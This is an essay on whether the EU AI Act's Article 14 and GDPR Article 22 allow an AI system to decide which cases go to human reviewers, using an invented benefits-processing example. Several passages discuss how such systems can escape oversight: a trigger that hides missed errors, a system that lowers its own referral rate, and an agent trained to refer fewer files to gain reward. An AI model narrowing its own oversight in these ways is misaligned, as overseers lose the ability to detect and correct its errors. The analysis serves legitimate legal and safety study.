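# Whether human oversight laws permit an AI system to decide when it is overseen

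## How an AI system can trigger its own review, and which laws apply

Organisations that use AI to make decisions often let the system finish most cases and send only some to staff. Many of these arrangements use self-triggered review, meaning that the AI system decides, while running, whether a case or action goes to a person. Laws on human oversight and automated decisions are mostly written on the assumption that someone at the company that built the system or the organisation that uses it has arranged the oversight. It is hard to determine whether self-triggered review satisfies those laws, and the European Union's AI Act and its data protection law address the question differently.

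In this invented example, a public authority that pays benefits uses an AI system to process 10,000 applications. Without human review, the system would decide 300 of them wrongly. It refers 1,000 applications to officials (the referred cases), and these include 210 of the errors. It decides the other 9,000 alone (the unreferred cases), and these include the remaining 90 errors. The trigger is whatever rule, threshold or judgement determines which cases are referred. Missed cases are those the system completed without a person but a competent reviewer would have decided differently, which here are the 90 errors among the unreferred cases.

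This is a fairly good trigger. A random draw of 1,000 applications would contain about 30 errors, so the trigger does seven times better than chance. If the officials correct every error in the files they receive, the share of wrong decisions falls from 3% to 0.9%. Nothing in the office's routine work reveals the other 90 errors, except that some applicants who were wrongly refused will appeal. Those who were wrongly paid mostly won't. To find the rest, the authority would need something like a random audit, in which people review cases drawn by chance, independently of the system's trigger.

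### Four designs for the trigger

Very different designs could produce the same figures. In the simplest, people write a fixed rule. The authority might have the system refer every application in which the declared income differs from the tax record by more than €500, and every application that the system proposes to refuse. The system arguably decides little here, because anyone who has the rule, the file and the proposed decision can work out whether the application will be referred. The weakness is that the people who write the rule have to foresee what will go wrong, and kinds of error they didn't think of go through without review.

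A confidence threshold divides the work differently. For each application *x*, the system proposes a decision and gives a score *c*(*x*) between 0 and 1, which is meant to estimate the probability that the proposal is right. People choose a cut-off *t*, and the system refers the application to an official whenever *c*(*x*) < *t*. Suppose that with a cut-off of 0.90, the system refers 1,000 files, 790 of which have nothing wrong, and misses 90 wrong decisions because their scores are 0.90 or higher. Raising the cut-off to 0.95 would send more files to officials, who might catch some of those 90 errors but would also read more files with nothing wrong. Even when people choose *t* carefully, how well the threshold works depends on how accurate the system's scores are.

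An agent may decide which files to refer without using a number. An agent is an AI system, nowadays usually built on a language model, that carries out a task over many steps and chooses its own actions, which can include asking a person. The authority might instruct it only to "consult an official if the file is unclear or the consequences for the applicant are serious". The agent then judges, file by file, whether to ask. Nobody can calculate from the instructions which 1,000 files it will refer, and it may refer one file but not another similar one. If too many errors get through, the authority has no number to adjust, but it can reword the instructions and check the results.

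A system can also revise its own criteria for requesting review. Suppose officials accept its proposals in nearly every referred file from self-employed applicants. The system treats this as evidence that such files need no review and stops referring them. Referrals fall from 1,000 to 700 the next month, though no one at the authority chose the reduction. The revision may be sensible, but the system would make the same change if officials had approved the proposals in haste rather than because they were correct.

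The AI Act allows for systems that change in use. Its definition of an AI system, in *Article 3* of the European Commission's online edition, includes systems that "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment". The same article defines a "substantial modification" as a change that was not foreseen or planned for in the initial conformity assessment (the check that a system meets the Act's requirements), and that either affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. Whether a change in the review trigger counts as a substantial modification therefore depends partly on whether the system's developer planned for the trigger to move, and how far.

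Real systems can combine these designs. For example, an authority could leave most files to an agent's judgement but have a fixed rule that sends every refusal to an official.

### Providers, deployers and overseers

The AI Act places duties on two main kinds of organisation, providers and deployers. The European Commission's text defines a provider as an organisation that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority, except for personal, non-professional purposes. If a software company builds the benefits system and sells it to the authority, the company is the provider and the authority is the deployer. If the authority commissions the system and puts it into service under its own name, it is both provider and deployer.

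The overseer is always a human being. The European Commission's *Article 14* page refers to "natural persons to whom human oversight is assigned". Article 3 does not define human oversight, so lawyers and engineers tend to use the phrases "human in the loop" and "human on the loop" loosely. Neither phrase appears in Article 14.

Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, try to define "in the loop" and "on the loop" by what the person's contribution causes. A person is in the loop if the process cannot produce a decision without them, and on the loop if the process produces decisions by default but they can prevent, change or override one. The label does not depend on how closely the person pays attention. An official who must approve each payment before it goes out is in the loop, even if they barely look at it, while an official who has ten minutes to veto a payment that will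 otherwise go out automatically is on the loop.

Read strictly, these definitions do not fit the benefits system as a whole. Officials are not in the loop for the whole system, because 9,000 decisions take effect without them, and they are not merely on the loop, because 1,000 applications wait until they act. Baum and Laux argue that the label depends on where one draws the boundary of the process. In their example, a car needs a person's confirmation before it changes lanes but picks its own route unless the person overrides it, so the person is in the loop for lane changes and on the loop for the route. In the benefits system, officials are in the loop for the referred cases. Nobody is in the loop for the other cases, and someone is on the loop only if the authority has given them the means to watch those decisions and stop them.

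In the car, the type of task determines the person's role, but in self-triggered review the trigger determines it separately for each application. Under three of the four designs, the outcome depends on a score, a judgement or a revised criterion that the system itself produces.

People can also exercise control in advance. Baum and Laux describe an "anticipatory" form of being on the loop, in which a person sets limits on what the system may do, inspects how it behaves and then adjusts the limits. A manager at the benefits authority who sets the confidence threshold and reviews it each month fits this description. If nobody can change the threshold once the system is running, they would class setting it as ordinary design. The idea suits fixed rules and thresholds. It can also cover an agent if someone keeps checking which files the agent refers and rewrites its instructions accordingly.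 If the system revises its own criteria, people keep an anticipatory role only if they set limits on those revisions and can change those limits.

Deciding referred cases is a different job from overseeing the system. Baum and Laux define an overseer as someone systematically prepared and positioned to monitor operations and to intervene where necessary, so as to substantially reduce the risks that the AI creates. Officials who only decide referred cases see the 1,000 files that the system selected and none of the other 9,000. They could decide every file correctly and still not know about the 90 missed cases. Baum and Laux accept that one person may hold both roles, but they warn of conflicts between them and of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine proposes. One of their remedies is a second, structurally independent overseer who reviews the pattern of decisions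 instead of individual files.

### A design duty and a decision rule

The benefits system raises two legal questions that people often confuse. The first is whether people can oversee the system as a whole. Article 14 of the AI Act addresses this question by requiring providers to design certain systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Providers must meet this duty before the first application arrives, and it applies to the system across all 10,000 applications.

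The other question is whether a person took part in a particular decision. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, restricts significant decisions about people "based solely on automated processing", and the United Kingdom has its own version of the rule. This is a decision rule that applies to each applicant separately, so the benefits authority has to comply with it 10,000 times. For the 1,000 referred cases, the authority can point to an official, and the argument will be about whether that official's review was meaningful. No official reviewed the other 9,000, so the authority needs another way to show that it complied.

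An authority can have human oversight of a system without human involvement in each decision, or the reverse. If the authority gave a well-trained overseer a live view of all decisions, a weekly random audit and the power to halt the system, that would go a long way towards showing that people can oversee it, yet most of the 9,000 applicants would still have received a decision that no person looked at. If officials instead had to click "approve" on all 10,000 applications and did so without reading them, a person would be formally involved in every decision, but nobody would be overseeing the system.

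Baum and Laux argue from this contrast that Article 22, as worded, seems to call for a person in the loop, a requirement that someone who merely rubber-stamps decisions could meet, whereas Article 14 calls for a person on the loop who is able to intervene. A well-run on-the-loop arrangement may therefore protect people better. Their structural argument is persuasive, but it needs care as a reading of the law, because they say they do not aim to explicate the AI Act's own terms, and regulators and courts may demand more of a human reviewer under Article 22 than its wording suggests.

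An organisation cannot choose between the AI Act's design duty and the GDPR's decision rule. Article 2(7) of the AI Act, as amended by the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), keeps data protection law in force alongside the Act and, with two specific exceptions, leaves the GDPR unaffected. A system that meets the design duty can still produce decisions that break the decision rule.

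### Whether the benefits system is high-risk

The design duty covers only high-risk AI systems, and a system can qualify as high-risk in two ways. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) set out the first, which applies when the AI is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, and the product needs a third-party conformity assessment. The second applies to uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as deciding who is eligible for essential public benefits.

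The benefits system belongs on that list, and its referrals do not remove it. The Annex III part of the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) bases classification on a system's intended purpose, which human involvement cannot change. A provider may claim an exemption for narrow procedural or preparatory tasks, and the degree of human involvement can help show that a task qualifies, but simply adding a requirement for human involvement is not enough.

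Splitting off the trigger and presenting it as a harmless sorting tool looks like a poor way for a provider to avoid high-risk classification. The European Commission's *Essential Services* page, a list of worked examples, does exclude from the benefits category a system that merely indicates which body or person should assess an application. But the trigger in the benefits example determines whether any official assesses the application at all. It is closer to another system on the page, which assesses healthcare applications to determine whether they need an in-depth examination by an outside body. The Commission counts that system as high-risk even when a case handler makes the decision to forward the file. The Commission also treats several AI systems as one where their joint outputs materially influence an individual decision, and its draft guidelines extend this to agents that act together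 for a high-risk purpose. The guidelines are a consultation draft from May 2026, so details may change.

### When the rules start to apply

Article 14 does not bind anyone yet. The high-risk rules were due to start on 2 August 2026 for Annex III systems. Days before that date, the EU amended the timetable through Regulation 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, which entered into force on 27 July 2026. Under the amended Article 113 in the European Union's official text, the high-risk requirements, Article 14 included, apply from:

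- 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of a use listed in Annex III;
- 2 August 2028 for AI in the regulated products covered by Annex I.

The legislators' stated reasons were late technical standards, late guidance and the slow creation of national authorities. Standards matter because a provider that follows an official "harmonised" standard is presumed to comply. Only one such standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, had come out by October 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service keeps up to date.

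The European Union moved machinery to a section of Annex I where Article 14 does not apply directly. The Commission must instead add matching requirements to the machinery rules, to apply by 2 August 2028. For other products, which remain under the main regime, the Commission may limit particular requirements, including human oversight, where sectoral law already gives equivalent protection.

The benefits system follows a separate timetable because a public authority uses it. If it first goes into service after 2 December 2027, it must comply from the start. If it is already in service by then, the European Union's transitional rule gives its provider and deployer until 2 August 2030, but the duties apply at once if its design changes significantly before that date. The recital explaining this rule provides no test for a system that rewrites its own referral criteria, which could arguably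 count either as a design change or as the system working as designed. The GDPR has no such grace period. Its Article 22 has applied since May 2018 and already covers the benefits system's decisions.

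## What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

Article 14 sets out what people must be able to do with a high-risk AI system and leaves most of the method to the provider. It does not mention systems that decide when to call a person. On the most convincing reading, review triggered by the system itself can be only part of the required human oversight, because the overseer also needs some view of the cases that the system did not refer. No court has tested that reading, since the duty does not apply until December 2027 at the earliest.

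### How much oversight, and of what kind

In the European Commission's consolidated text, paragraph 1 requires providers to design a high-risk system, including its interface, so that natural persons can oversee it effectively "during the period in which" it is in use. This wording refers to a period of use rather than to individual decisions. An authority that has someone watch the benefits system for as long as it runs could meet it even if that person never opens most of the applications.

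The paragraph's other requirements are stricter. The overseers must be natural persons, so a second AI system that checks the first can help them but cannot replace them. The oversight must also be effective, though the article does not define "effective". If the authority gives its overseer an interface that shows only the 1,000 applications the system selected for referral, it is hard to call that effective oversight of a system that decides 10,000.

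Under paragraph 2, human oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. The trigger in the benefits example gets good results, but the paragraph particularly emphasises risks that persist after the provider has met the Act's other requirements, such as accuracy. A defender of the trigger will count all 300 errors as the persisting risk and point out that human review removes 210 of them, while a critic will say the persisting risk is the 90 errors nobody reviews. The wording fits either view, though "minimise" makes it awkward for a provider to ignore the 90 when a check that takes little effort would find some of them.

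The same paragraph covers foreseeable misuse. If a manager can clear a backlog by lowering the confidence cut-off far below the provider's recommended range, so that hardly any files reach officials, some manager probably will. The provider has to account for that in the design.

Paragraph 3 requires oversight measures to be commensurate with the system's risks, its level of autonomy and the context of use. Organisations adopt self-triggered review to let a system do more alone, but the more cases it completes without a person, the more oversight paragraph 3 requires. The required oversight also depends on the harm that errors would cause. A system that wrongly refuses housing support to ninety families poses a greater risk than one that makes ninety small overpayments, even if their error rates are the same.

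In *AI Agents Under EU Law*, Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) treat the type of oversight as a result of the risk assessment, so it depends on the risks and autonomy of the particular system. On that view, a provider could not choose self-triggered review because it saves staff time and then justify it afterwards. The provider would have to show from the assessment why this system, in this use, can safely complete the cases it does not refer to a person.

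### The case for permission

The case for allowing self-triggered review rests on four features of the text:

1. Article 14 fixes no moment at which a person must act. People must be able to oversee the system over a period of use.
2. Providers may build oversight measures into the system itself.
3. The system must enable people to act, but nobody has to act on every decision.
4. The abilities that paragraph 4 lists apply only "as appropriate and proportionate".

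If all of this is right, a provider can build in a mechanism that refers doubtful cases to a person and lets the system complete the rest.

Several scholars agree that Article 14 does not require a person to take part in each decision. Baum and Laux infer this from the overseer's supervisory role. In *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, an economic model of liability for failed oversight, Bauer (2026) infers it from the text, which requires that a human be able to override the system but not that one be present.

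Paragraph 3's provision for built-in measures gives only limited support to letting a system decide when it is overseen. A trigger that the provider builds in can count as such a measure, but the measure has to secure oversight by people, and a trigger does so only when it fires. A system whose trigger never fired would contain the measure but receive no oversight. The provider must also identify built-in measures before the system goes on the market. A written rule or a fixed cut-off easily meets that requirement. An agent's case-by-case judgement fits less well, and a system that revises its own criteria fits worst, because after six months it may be running on a trigger that the provider never identified.

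Article 14 does emphasize ability, but an authority that relies on the word "enabled" must then show that its overseer could really step in. Bauer points out that nobody can see this ability in the system's output, and that it decays when the system is good. A regulator can check that the authority appointed and trained an overseer, but this proves little about whether the overseer would catch an error. An overseer who has no reason to open a file is also poorly placed to step in.

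The phrase "as appropriate and proportionate" in paragraph 4 lets a provider give fewer tools to the overseer of a low-stakes system than to the overseer of one that refuses people benefits. The phrase does not appear in paragraph 1, which requires effective oversight. Because paragraph 4 implements the earlier paragraphs, a provider can use the phrase to adjust the listed abilities but can hardly use it to drop effective oversight.

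These features of the text show that a system may choose which cases go to a person, but not that reviewing those cases is enough.

### Biometric identification, where the system has no choice

Paragraph 5 indirectly supports the view that the Act permits an AI system to decide when it is overseen, because it shows how the legislators wrote a rule when they wanted people to check every result. It applies to remote biometric identification systems, which identify people at a distance, typically by comparing faces on camera with a database. The organisation using such a system may not act or decide on the basis of an identification until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it.

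A stadium operator might lawfully use such a system to recognise people it has banned. Even if the system matched a visitor's face with a confidence of 0.99, two members of staff would have to confirm the match before anyone turned the visitor away. A confidence threshold cannot reduce that number, so a trigger could at most call in a third person for difficult matches.

Paragraph 5 imposes this check "in addition" to the measures that paragraph 3 already requires. If Article 14 required a person to approve every output of every high-risk system, most of paragraph 5 would be redundant, because it would add only the need for a second person.

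Under the two-person rule, the system still partly determines what people see. The two checkers verify identifications, so they have nothing to verify when the system fails to match a face. If a banned visitor walks past unrecognised, the rule doesn't require anyone to look at the footage. It therefore protects people against false matches, while missed matches fall under the general duties in paragraphs 1 to 4.

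The two-person requirement does not apply to systems for law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law treats it as disproportionate. This exception could become wide in practice, because public authorities in these fields have obvious uses for remote identification. A police force needs such a law and cannot decide for itself that two checkers are too many. The text does not state whether one checker must remain when the exception applies. Paragraphs 1 to 4 still apply, so a police force that let its system choose which matches a person checks would face the same questions as the benefits authority.

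### What the referred cases cannot show

The case against permission comes from paragraph 4. It requires the provider to supply the system in such a way that the overseer can:

- (a) understand its capacities and limitations and monitor its operation, so as to detect and address anomalies, malfunctions and unexpected performance;
- (b) remain aware of automation bias;
- (c) interpret its output correctly;
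- (d) decide "in any particular situation" not to use it, or to disregard, override or reverse its output;
- (e) intervene in its operation or stop it, so that it halts in a safe state.

If the authority's overseer sees only the 1,000 referred applications, the only error rate they can observe is 21%, or 210 applications with errors. The rate is 1% among the 9,000 unreferred applications and 3% across all 10,000, but the overseer cannot work out either figure from the referred files. Because 790 of those files contain no errors, the overseer could reasonably conclude that the system is too cautious and ask for a lower cut-off, without knowing that it already misses 90 errors.

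The problem gets worse when the input files change. Suppose a large employer introduces a new payslip format, which the system misreads with high confidence, and wrong decisions among the unreferred files rise from 90 to 400. The fault that causes these errors also keeps the files' confidence scores above the cut-off, so the system refers none of them and the inbox looks the same as it did the month before. Point (a) requires that an overseer be able to detect this kind of malfunction, but an overseer whose only source of information is the trigger could not do so.

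Point (d) has two possible readings. The narrow reading requires only that the overseer have the power to reverse any decision, which a search function with a "reverse" button provides for all 10,000 applications. The broad reading also requires a realistic opportunity to use that power. The wording better supports the broad reading, since the overseer must be able to decide whether to override, and people don't make decisions about files they have no reason to open. But taken to its limit, the broad reading would require somebody to look at every application, which would contradict the proportionality phrase and leave paragraph 5 with little to add. A sensible middle position is that the overseer must be able to open any case and must have some way, independent of the trigger, of learning which cases to open.

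In self-triggered review, automation bias, the subject of point (b), may lead officials to accept the system's proposal in a file it has referred, and to treat the absence of a referral as a sign that nothing is wrong. Bauer cites an experiment on the first effect, in which 40 clinicians looked for ruptures of a knee ligament on MRI scans. Automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors they made with AI assistance. This is one small medical study, and it does not measure how people respond when a system makes no referral. It does suggest that sending every file to a person would not solve the problem, because the clinicians were looking at the scans themselves.

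Self-triggered review does less damage to the ability in point (c). An official needs to know why a file was referred, and a note such as "declared income differs from the tax record by €2,300" is easy to interpret. The official can interpret a score of 0.85 only if the provider has checked that about 85% of proposals with that score are correct. An agent can write a plausible reason for each referral, but the official can't be sure that this reason caused the referral. The system usually gives no reason for not referring a file, so the official has nothing to interpret unless the provider makes the system record one.

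### Whether logs, monitoring, audits and a stop control fill the gap

A provider can accept all this and reply that the trigger is only one part of the design. Providers usually add logs, live monitoring, random audits and a stop control, each of which provides something that the referred cases lack.

If the system logs the data, score, proposal and outcome for each application, the overseer can open any of the 9,000 unreferred cases and reverse it, which satisfies the narrow reading of point (d). But logs help to find mistakes only if somebody reads them and knows what to look for. The record of each payment in the authority's own database is also better evidence than an agent's account of what it did and why, because an agent that misinterpreted a file will probably describe it wrongly too.

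Baum and Laux distinguish review that can still change a decision from review that can only improve later ones. Their distinction depends on whether the person can intervene before the decision takes effect, regardless of how many hours have passed. If the authority holds all payments and refusals overnight, and an overseer goes through the day's log before releasing them, that is live oversight with a delay. If the decisions go out at once and the overseer reads the log on Friday, the overseer can fix the system but can't prevent that week's errors.

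With live monitoring, the overseer watches all decisions, not only the referrals. Nobody can read 10,000 applications, so in practice they watch totals and averages, such as refusals per day, referrals per day and average award by type of household. This could reveal the payslip problem, because refusals of that employer's staff would jump even though referrals did not. It works less well for errors that are scattered or build up slowly. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, note the well-known problem that people monitoring a system lose attention and grow used to anomalies. They also argue that aggregate figures are too coarse to prevent some harms, because the pattern becomes visible only after the harm has occurred.

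A random audit answers the objection under point (a) most directly, because it selects files independently of the trigger. If officials review 300 randomly chosen applications from the 9,000 that were not referred, they should find about 3 of the 90 errors, and the probability of finding at least one is about 95%. With a sample of only 50, that probability falls to about 39%. From an audit of 300, the authority can therefore learn that its trigger misses errors, and very roughly how many. If errors jumped to 400 after the change of payslips, the same audit would find about 13, and the overseer would know that something had gone wrong.

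The audit corrects only 3 of the 90 wrong decisions, so it helps the overseer understand and monitor the system much more than it helps the applicants who were wrongly assessed. It can also miss a problem that affects a small group. If 40 of the 90 errors concerned applicants with foreign payslips, there would be about a one-in-four chance that the sample included none of those 40. The authority could address this by drawing extra files from groups it considers vulnerable, but it would have to identify those groups in advance.

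For point (e), it matters whether the stop control depends on the system. If an overseer stops an agent by sending it a message, the agent has to read and obey the message, and a malfunctioning agent might not. A control that cuts off the agent's access to the payment system works whatever the agent does. For the benefits system, a safe state is easy to describe, since new decisions stop and applications wait in a queue for officials. But a stop control doesn't help the overseer detect a problem, and an overseer who sees only an ordinary-looking inbox has no reason to use it.

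There is a good argument that a design combining the trigger with a searchable log, a random audit, a view of the totals and an independent stop control satisfies Article 14, at least for a system like this one. The overseer can then reach unreferred cases without relying on the trigger. Under paragraph 3, the required audit size and waiting time for decisions depend on the stakes. If the authority relies on the trigger alone, I cannot see how it could comply with point (a).

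### Agents that act faster than people can follow

The benefits system makes one decision per application, and officials can usually reverse it. Article 14 is harder to apply to agents that take many steps. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, argue that paragraph 4 assumes an overseer can understand a system's behaviour in real time, and that halting or reversing its actions is technically feasible. They argue that this kind of control is difficult to establish over agents. Agents may work at a speed and scale that people can't follow, sometimes in interacting groups, and researchers have only a limited understanding of how they reach decisions.

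Gardhouse and colleagues argue that a kill switch triggered by certain events works only if somebody can specify those events in advance, which is often impossible when an agent meets new situations. A rule that calls a person when certain events occur has the same problem. Rolling back an agent's actions requires a safe earlier state to return to, and there may be none once the agent has sent a letter or paid someone who has since spent the money. Gardhouse and colleagues add that the provider of an agent often builds it on another company's model and may not get enough information about that model to explain its limits to an overseer.

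Nannini and colleagues also warn that reinforcement learning (training a system by rewarding certain results) may lead an agent to evade oversight. This could affect a trigger. If training rewards completed files and counts a referral as incomplete, the agent can get more reward by referring fewer files, though nobody intended that.

Baum, Kiener and colleagues offer the most developed defence of triggers for agents. In their scheme, a form of anticipatory oversight, a person sets limits in advance and adjusts them after inspecting what the agent did. Escalation conditions, such as uncertainty thresholds and hand-offs, determine when a person steps in during the work. They argue that the ability to inspect the agent's conduct serves point (a) of Article 14(4), clearly stated instructions serve point (c), and the ability to change those instructions, together with safeguards around the agent,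 serves points (d) and (e).

This supports some forms of self-triggered review more than others. The safeguards they rely on for points (d) and (e) include uncertainty detectors and hand-offs at the system's boundary, outside the agent's own reasoning. An agent that relies only on its own judgement about when to ask lacks that protection. Their scheme also depends on someone reading the record afterwards, including the parts where the agent didn't call anyone.

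In the paper's running example, an agent manages the correspondence of a research group's leader. It answers routine messages, declines minor requests and passes on what needs attention. Suppose it keeps declining a student's requests for supervision because other commitments look more urgent. Each refusal may be defensible and may not meet any condition for escalation, yet the student ends up without supervision. The leader can discover this only by looking at the pattern of refusals.

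Baum and colleagues acknowledge that written instructions, inspection schedules and records of revisions can create an illusion of control, in which an organisation satisfies a checklist without changing what the agent does. They believe their scheme makes this easier to spot but does not prevent it. They also limit their account to a single person supervising one or more agents, and say it needs further work before it extends to an institution in that role. This is a serious limit for Article 14, because many users of high-risk systems are public authorities and companies.

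Paragraph 1 still applies to a high-risk agent that is too fast or too opaque for anyone to oversee effectively. Nannini and colleagues conclude that high-risk agents whose behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace cannot currently meet the Act's requirements. Baum and colleagues say that organisations should wait to deploy such agents if they cannot yet achieve the anticipatory oversight the agents need. Gardhouse and colleagues put more of the blame on the Act and call on policymakers to change their approach. Their criticism is a good reason to amend Article 14, but it doesn't justify a provider interpreting the current text as if it lacked these requirements.

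### The Commission's draft guidelines

Human review does not take a system out of the high-risk class, because classification depends on intended purpose. The European Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 treat human oversight as a requirement that applies once a system is high-risk, so a provider cannot use it to avoid Article 14.

Under the draft, as Bauer describes it, involving a person does not take a system out of the high-risk class if that person cannot in fact overturn its output. The Commission's general statement is stricter, because it keeps the system in that class even if the person can overturn every output.

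The exemption for narrow procedural or preparatory tasks has two limits that affect self-triggered review. It does not cover systems that profile people, and a system that automatically evaluates applicants' personal circumstances will often do so. The draft also allows a procedural component to avoid high-risk classification only if it is genuinely separable and does not feed or structure outputs that materially influence the examination of an individual case. The trigger in the benefits example would probably not meet that test.

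The guidelines are still a draft, according to the European Commission's page. The Commission published them on 19 May 2026, and the law firm DLA Piper (2026) gave 23 July as the closing date for comments. Secure Privacy, a compliance vendor, reports that the Commission had extended the deadline from 23 June and promised a final version by the end of 2026. Even if adopted, the guidelines would not be binding, because only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively.

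The guidelines also do not explain what Article 14 requires of a high-risk system. The European Commission confines them to classification and plans separate guidance on the requirements. According to Nannini and colleagues, the draft technical standard that should cover human oversight, prEN 18229-1, was still a confidential working document in early 2026. It was still unpublished in October, according to the European Parliament's timeline. Until one of these texts appears, a provider that builds self-triggered review into a high-risk system has to rely on its own reading of the article.

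## Who must set the trigger: the provider, the deployer or the system

Under the AI Act, the provider must choose the oversight measures before the system goes on sale, and the deployer then puts them into practice. The Act assigns none of this to the system itself, so the more a system decides about when it is overseen, the harder the arrangement is to fit within the Act. An agent's judgement about when it needs oversight can fit if the provider has tested and limited it. A system that revises its own criteria fits only if its revisions stay within changes the provider assessed in advance.

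### What the provider settles and what the deployer does

Article 14(3), in the European Commission's text, allows the provider to leave oversight measures for the deployer to implement, but the provider must still identify them before sale. For the benefits system, the provider might lock the confidence cut-off at 0.90 or let the authority choose any value between 0.88 and 0.97.

Article 9 limits how the provider may set such numbers. It requires a risk management process that runs for the system's whole life. According to the European Commission's *Article 9* page, the provider must use design to remove or reduce the risks this process finds, as far as is technically feasible, and add controls for those it cannot eliminate. A trigger is one of these controls, so if the benefits system misreads a common type of payslip and the provider could correct the software, sending those files to officials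 does not replace that correction.

Providers must also test the system before sale, against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that they defined beforehand. One metric for a trigger is the share of errors it refers, which is 70% in the benefits example (210 of 300). Another is the share of unreferred cases that are wrong, which is 1% (90 of 9,000). The provider might pass the system if it refers at least 65% of errors and gets no more than 1.2% of unreferred cases wrong. To measure either figure, people have to work out the right decision for many files that the system did not refer.

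Article 13 requires the provider to describe the oversight measures in the instructions for use. The authority needs to know which cut-offs the provider allows and how many errors get through at each, so it would learn very little from a statement such as "The system refers uncertain cases to staff". The provider must also disclose differences in performance between groups, as Gardhouse and colleagues point out, so the authority should learn whether the trigger works less well for some applicants.

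The deployer's duties are in Article 26. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, deployers must use the system in line with the instructions, monitor how it operates, and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If a deployer has reason to think the system may present a risk even when staff follow the instructions, it must suspend use and inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority. For example, if a monthly audit of 300 unreferred files normally finds 3 errors and one month finds 13, the deployer would probably have such a reason. A deployer that never checks unreferred files is unlikely to have one, however badly the trigger works.

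A provider can sell an AI system without anyone outside the company checking its trigger. According to the European Commission's *Article 43* page, which does not yet include the Digital Omnibus's changes to that article, providers of most Annex III systems can carry out the conformity assessment themselves. Only some biometric systems need a notified body, an independent organisation that assesses products. The Act lets people choose the trigger, but for a benefits system those people usually work for the company that sells it.

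### Which designs leave the choice to people

With a fixed rule, people have made the whole choice and the system only applies it. The rule "refer every application that the system proposes to refuse" complicates this slightly, because the system's own proposal determines whether an application is referred. If it wrongly proposes to pay an application, that application is not referred. But people chose the rule knowing this, and the provider can measure how often such errors happen.

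A confidence threshold also fits the Act, provided that someone has tested the scores and the cut-off together. Changing the model can make that test out of date. Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, a paper for the think tank CERRE, considers a recruitment system whose accuracy changes significantly when its vendor replaces the underlying general-purpose model with a newer version. If a new model in the benefits system gave higher scores to nearly every file, referrals might fall from 1,000 to 600 even though the cut-off was still 0.90 and nobody had decided to reduce oversight.

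A trigger can change after an update to a different product. In another of Schnurr's examples, a hospital ward uses an AI system that warns staff when a patient is deteriorating. Its alert threshold depends on a risk class that another vendor's system assigned to the patient before surgery, and low-risk patients get a looser threshold to limit the number of alarms. The other vendor then recalibrates its system on newer patient data. The risk scores now have a different basis, so the warning system may perform worse although nobody has changed it. The ward now has a trigger that neither provider chose, even though each chose its own part carefully.

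An agent has more to decide. If the authority tells it to consult an official when "the consequences for the applicant are serious", the agent decides what counts as serious, even though people chose the words. Recital 73, which helps to interpret Article 14 but imposes no duties of its own, suggests why this is a problem. Under the wording on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents* page, high-risk systems should, where appropriate, have built-in operational constraints that the system itself cannot override. The recital also calls for mechanisms that help overseers decide whether, when and how to intervene. In Principle's legal commentary, *Human oversight of AI systems*, treats these mechanisms as one of the functions that human oversight needs. On this view, the system informs a decision that belongs to the overseer. An agent that decides whether an official hears about a file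 takes over much of that decision, unless the official has another way to find the file.

A system that revises its own criteria goes further still, because it makes a choice that Article 14(3) gives to the provider.

### Whether testing an agent's judgement in advance is enough

A provider might answer that it did identify the measure: the agent's judgement, which it documented, tested and found to refer 70% of errors to a human. Article 9 allows statistical evidence, and nobody can fully explain why a confidence score came out at 0.89 rather than 0.91. The provider could argue that if the Act allows an opaque score, it should also allow an opaque judgement that performs as well.

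This argument is good but incomplete, because Article 9 also requires testing to ensure that the system performs consistently for its intended purpose, which agents can have trouble doing. The provider could test this by running each of 500 test files ten times. If the agent refers some files in only six of the ten runs, whether those applicants reach an official depends on chance. The results also hold only for the wording that the provider tested. If the authority can change "serious consequences" to "very serious consequences", it needs to know whether the agent still passes.

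Testing the trigger also differs from testing oversight. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) contrasts effective human oversight, which traditional compliance testing cannot easily address, with requirements such as accurate outputs, which organisations can test using standards and quality thresholds. A provider can measure how often an agent refers the files it should, but that figure doesn't show whether the officials who receive them can recognise an error, or whether anyone would notice if the agent stopped referring a whole class of files.

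The Commission has not settled who must set the trigger. Its page *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* confirms that the rules for AI systems cover agents, but describes the Commission's thinking on agents as "only preliminary".

The most reasonable reading is that a provider may count an agent's tested judgement as one oversight measure, but should not rely on it where a missed case would do serious harm. Tests cover the kinds of file the testers thought of, and the agent will eventually receive others. For the benefits system, the provider could let the agent decide when to ask an official about small changes in payment, while a fixed rule sends every proposed refusal to an official.

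### A system that lowers its own referral rate

When the benefits system stopped referring files from self-employed applicants, referrals fell from 1,000 to 700. The provider must have the system assessed again only if this change is a substantial modification. Article 3(23) defines that as an unforeseen change that either affects compliance or alters the intended purpose (Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026, a law firm's marked-up text).

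The system still decides on benefits, so its purpose has not changed, but its compliance may well have. If 30 of the 300 files contain errors that hurried officials had been approving, missed cases rise from 90 to 120. The error rate among unreferred cases rises from 1% to about 1.3%, and the share of errors that the system refers falls from 70% to 60%. Both figures fail the thresholds that the provider set before sale.

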